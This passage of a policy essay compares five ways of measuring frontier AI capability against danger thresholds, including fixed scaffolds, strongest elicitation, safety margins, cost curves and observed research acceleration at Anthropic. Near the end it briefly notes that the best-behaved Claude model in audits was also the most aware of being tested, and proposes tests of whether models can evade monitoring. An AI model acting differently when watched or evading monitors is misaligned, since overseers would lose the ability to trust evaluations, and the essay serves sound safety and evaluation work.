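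The estimates are now mainly of historical interest. They describe models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and current models have absorbed some of the techniques into their weights. Their unit is also dated, because "ten times the training compute" no longer corresponds to a definite amount of ability. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations of training compute, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The value of an algorithm can also depend on the size of the training run. In an invented example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large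 run four times as efficient.

Newer estimates use other units, such as the cost savings that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Another comparison holds the quality of the pretrained model roughly fixed, using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss. On AECI, Anthropic's internal index of results from many benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5, which had a clearly better pretrained model, scored only 137. Reinforcement learning on the scale of o1 probably costs far more than the fine-tuning in the 2023 survey, so an outsider couldn't easily repeat it. Still, these figures confirm that testing a pretrained model shows a developer only part of what a system built on it will be able to do.

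No recent survey seems to track how much a single finished model improves over time as scaffolds get better. That number matters most for setting a threshold, and the five possible measures below deal with its absence in different ways.

### Measure 1: the model in a fixed public scaffold

The simplest option is to test every model in the same published scaffold with the same budget. Anyone can repeat the test, and the scaffold can't explain a rise from one model to the next. Anthropic didn't do this when it compared Claude Fable 5.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra on AECI, its own index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in a public one, which could account for some or all of the three-point difference.

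Someone who wants to misuse a model can ignore the official scaffold. In DeltaML-Bench, for example, a test with only the plain scaffold would have missed most of what GPT-5 could do with the more elaborate ARG.

Lowering the danger threshold by a set amount can't correct for a fixed scaffold in every model, because better scaffolds help some models more than others. ARG, for example, helped GPT-5 far more than it helped Claude Sonnet 4. Even if better scaffolds typically add 20 points, requiring safeguards 20 points earlier would not suit every model. A fixed scaffold works better as an early warning that prompts fuller tests than as the basis for judging a model safe.

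### Measure 2: the strongest known elicitation

In its framework, OpenAI already asks its testers to use the best scaffolds available. This fits the threat better, because a capable attacker, or a laboratory trying to speed up its own research, will use the best scaffold it can find.

However, the result depends on how hard the tester tries. A developer that puts more effort into elicitation makes its own model more likely to fail the test, so it has a reason to stop early. Testers also can't know which scaffold is best, and METR's experience with Codex suggests that the developer's own product is not necessarily the best. Open Philanthropy makes a broader criticism. Many safety commitments take the form "if a model can do this, then we will do that", which works only if evaluations are accurate, and Open Philanthropy argues that evaluations are not on track to be accurate enough to support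 such commitments.

One answer is to give outside evaluators access similar to that of a company's own staff. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to do this for independent evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They could check whether a test used the company's best scaffold, though they couldn't test scaffolds that nobody has written yet. They would have much more evidence than METR did in 2025, when it had to rely on OpenAI's written assurance.

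### Measure 3: the strongest elicitation plus a margin

Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", meaning that safeguards start at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. A developer could apply it as follows:

current score + expected gain before the next test < danger line

The expected gain should cover everything that could improve results without changing the weights, including better search and a better computing environment. A better environment can raise scores, as it did when Toledo and colleagues reran AIDE.

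The weak point is the size of the margin, because progress can speed up after a developer sets it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. A margin meant to last six months at the old pace would have lasted just over three at the new one. This trend includes new models, so it probably overstates how fast a single finished model improves. A developer that used this trend to set its margin would often impose safeguards too early, which also has drawbacks.

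Supporters of a margin can answer that forecasts are testable. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared six ways of predicting AI agents' benchmark scores by backtesting them, which means using earlier data to predict results that are already known. Some methods predict a score directly from a model's release date or training compute, while others first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score. A developer could test its margin too by publishing the gain it expects, rerunning the same weights with the best scaffold six months later, and comparing the actual gain with the forecast. A few rounds of this would start to build the missing record of how finished models improve.

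### Measure 4: a curve of performance against cost

A developer could report the success rate at several budgets, rather than a single score, and identify the budget at which it crosses the danger threshold. If that budget is $20,000 per task, a company or a government could afford it, but most individuals could not.

McFadyen and colleagues already report results at several token limits. The 2023 survey gives an older example of how a budget can change results. A 300-million-parameter version of AlphaCode, a model for programming contests, beat a 9-billion-parameter version when the smaller model took a million samples per problem and the larger one took 1,000. The larger model would have ranked higher if both had taken the same number of samples.

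A cost curve has to match what the user can check. An attacker can often see at once whether they have broken into a computer. For such tasks, pass@k is the right score because one success is enough. A research team with 100 proposed training methods still has to find the good one, so best-of-k with a realistic selector is more appropriate.

It is hard to know what a given actor can afford, and the answer changes as prices fall. If prices fall tenfold each year, the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use, a result that costs $100,000 today would cost $10,000 in a year. A developer can date the curve and move it along the cost axis as prices change. Extending the curve beyond the largest budget tested is much riskier, because very different results at high k can fit the same data at low k, as Singh and Singh showed. The developer should therefore run at least some tasks at the full budget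 of the richest actor it is worried about.

### Measure 5: observed effects

The last option is to measure what AI is already doing in the world. That measurement includes the effects of better scaffolds and larger budgets, so nobody has to separate them from the model's.

Anthropic uses a threshold of this kind. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models' overall capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

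Anthropic also publishes an estimate of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how people carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the automation on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL4, AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

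By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The rise is too large to dismiss, although Claude models both gathered the evidence and rated it, so a bias they share could affect the whole estimate. The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would go only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also made people much faster at the other 74%, the total speedup could be far larger. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, similarly includes a guess that engineers may be less than twice as productive even if AI writes 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value.

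METR spent months inside Anthropic trying to measure how much progress had sped up. Its central estimate was that capabilities had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, although Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" it. Because the range starts at 1.3, Cotra's conclusion is plausible but not certain.

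Cotra also explains why doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labor. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose growth in compute used to supply half of all progress and hasn't sped up. Algorithms must then improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and computing power stays fixed, labor has to increase by the square of the speedup, or ninefold. Cotra's estimate for this increase ranges from fourfold to ninefold. The current figure may be nearer tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The model is very simple, but it shows that a threshold of "twice as fast" is much higher when it refers to a company's overall progress than when it refers to the work of its staff.

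The serious drawbacks of a threshold based on effects are that outsiders can rarely check it and that it can react late. Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July 15 models was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, and it published this view almost four months later. At twice its former speed, the company would have made progress in that time that used to take more than seven months.

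Experiments can sometimes measure an effect before it happens in the real world. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without, to see how much the model helps. The result still depends on the scaffold the novices get.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues for using several measures at once. He is responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan and Pachocki both want to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight.

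Pretraining loss is about as close as one can get to measuring the model alone, since it comes before reinforcement learning, tools and scaffolds. Pachocki values it because a single number covers a wide range of abilities, doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do, and is available before the riskier stages of training begin. As 机器之心 reports, Kaplan sees three drawbacks:

- Loss misses what later training adds. A limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on AECI.
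- A developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing the final phase of pretraining, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Faking a low score on a capability index would require either a worse product or a lie.
- A limit on pretraining would push laboratories toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated audits, four recent Claude models showed less misaligned behavior the stronger their pretrained model was. This evidence is preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model was also the most aware of being tested.

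The third drawback applies to any threshold that covers only one source of ability. A limit on scores in a simple scaffold, for example, would encourage developers to focus on elaborate scaffolds.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index after training and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. He would also measure how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved. This is the most convincing published proposal because each measure covers something the others miss. It still needs a margin, because a capability index is also a score from one scaffold and one budget.

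### One model under all five measures

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer considers a model dangerous once it can solve 50% of a set of research engineering tasks. The best internal scaffold solves 41% at $1,000 per task, and each tenfold increase in the budget adds 8 percentage points. The developer expects better scaffolds to add 2 points a month and plans to test again in six months.

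| Measure | How the developer applies it | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed public scaffold | Simple loop, $100 per task | 28% | Pass |
| 2. Strongest known elicitation | Best internal scaffold, $1,000 per task | 41% | Pass |
| 3. Elicitation plus margin | 41% + (6 × 2) points | 53% | Fail |
| 4. Cost curve | Best internal scaffold, $20,000 per task | 51% | Fail |
| 5. Observed effects | Nobody has used the model yet | – | None |

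Under the first measure, the model looks 22 points below the danger threshold. Under the third, it will cross the threshold before the next test. If the developer shortened the testing interval to four months, the expected score would be 49% and the model would pass.

The fourth verdict depends on how much the actor can spend. The curve crosses 50% at about $13,300 per task, so the model fails for an organization that can spend $20,000 and passes for one that can spend $1,000. If prices fall tenfold a year, the second organization's score rises by another two-thirds of a percentage point each month. Together with better scaffolds, this would bring it to 50% in about three and a half months.

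Even the pass under the second measure is uncertain. If the set has 100 tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error is about 5 points, so 41% is less than two standard errors below the threshold.

### Open weights, hosted models and internal use

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, even if later tests show that the model is dangerous. The margin therefore has to cover the model's whole useful life rather than the months until the next test. It also has to cover fine-tuning by strangers, which the 2023 survey found to be cheap and effective. In the invented example, a margin of only five months would put the model over the line. A cost curve is still useful, but the budget that matters is that of the richest group likely to misuse the model, and the developer will never see what that group spends.

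A company that hosts a model on its own servers can withdraw it, add safeguards or limit a customer's spending, so it can accept a smaller safety margin if it tests often. The second measure is still necessary because customers bring their own scaffolds. The fourth becomes more practical because the company can see how much computation its customers use. A spending limit helps only if the curve shows that the model is safe below that limit and customers can't get around it by opening several accounts.

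When a model is used only inside a laboratory, its most important user has the best scaffolds and the largest budget from the first day. A test before public release may come months too late. According to 机器之心, the strongest model in use within Anthropic in November 2026 scored 186.3 on AECI, 6.9 points above the best model the company had released. An outsider who tested only released models would have underestimated the capability of the model already helping with research.

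The second and fifth measures matter most in this case, with the fourth applied to the laboratory's own budget. Published proposals are similar. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for AI legislation, which include evaluators with employee-like access and a speed limit on self-improvement, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also suggested that a laboratory should wait some days before using a new model for capabilities research, and Kaplan supports the idea. A few days would be enough for many day-long attempts in parallel, but the open-ended research projects that Kirgis and colleagues set took up to six days each, not counting grading.

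### When to test again

Laws in California and New York use 10^26 operations of training compute to define a frontier model. McCandlish argues that this threshold misses capable models. IT之家 reports that McCandlish wants rules to also consider actual capabilities and the speed of AI-driven research. Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers. That would bring more models under the rules, but no compute threshold can detect a new scaffold, because building one involves no training run.

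Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a better trigger. It called for a new assessment when a model's performance had improved as much as it would with four times the effective compute, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The second condition applies even if the weights haven't changed, but its fixed period is a weakness because the pace of improvement varies.

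A developer that uses a margin can calculate the interval instead:

longest safe interval = (danger line − current score) / expected gain per month

In the example, this gives an interval of 9 / 2 = 4.5 months. If progress becomes twice as fast, the interval falls to a little over two months. The interval can be longer for a model far below the threshold, but a model close to it may need safeguards at once because no practical interval is short enough.

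Some events should bring the next test forward. The clearest is a new scaffold that beats the one used in the last test. A developer can check for this with little compute by rerunning the old weights on a small, fixed set of tasks. One pass through MLE-bench Lite, for instance, takes at most 528 GPU-hours. A single pass is too noisy to detect a gain of two points, so the developer would need to repeat it or react only to larger changes. A sharp fall in prices should also bring the test forward, because it shifts the whole cost curve. So should a jump in observed effects. Claude's share of Anthropic's research went from under 1% to 26% in six months, so a laboratory that measured it only once a year could have missed the entire rise.
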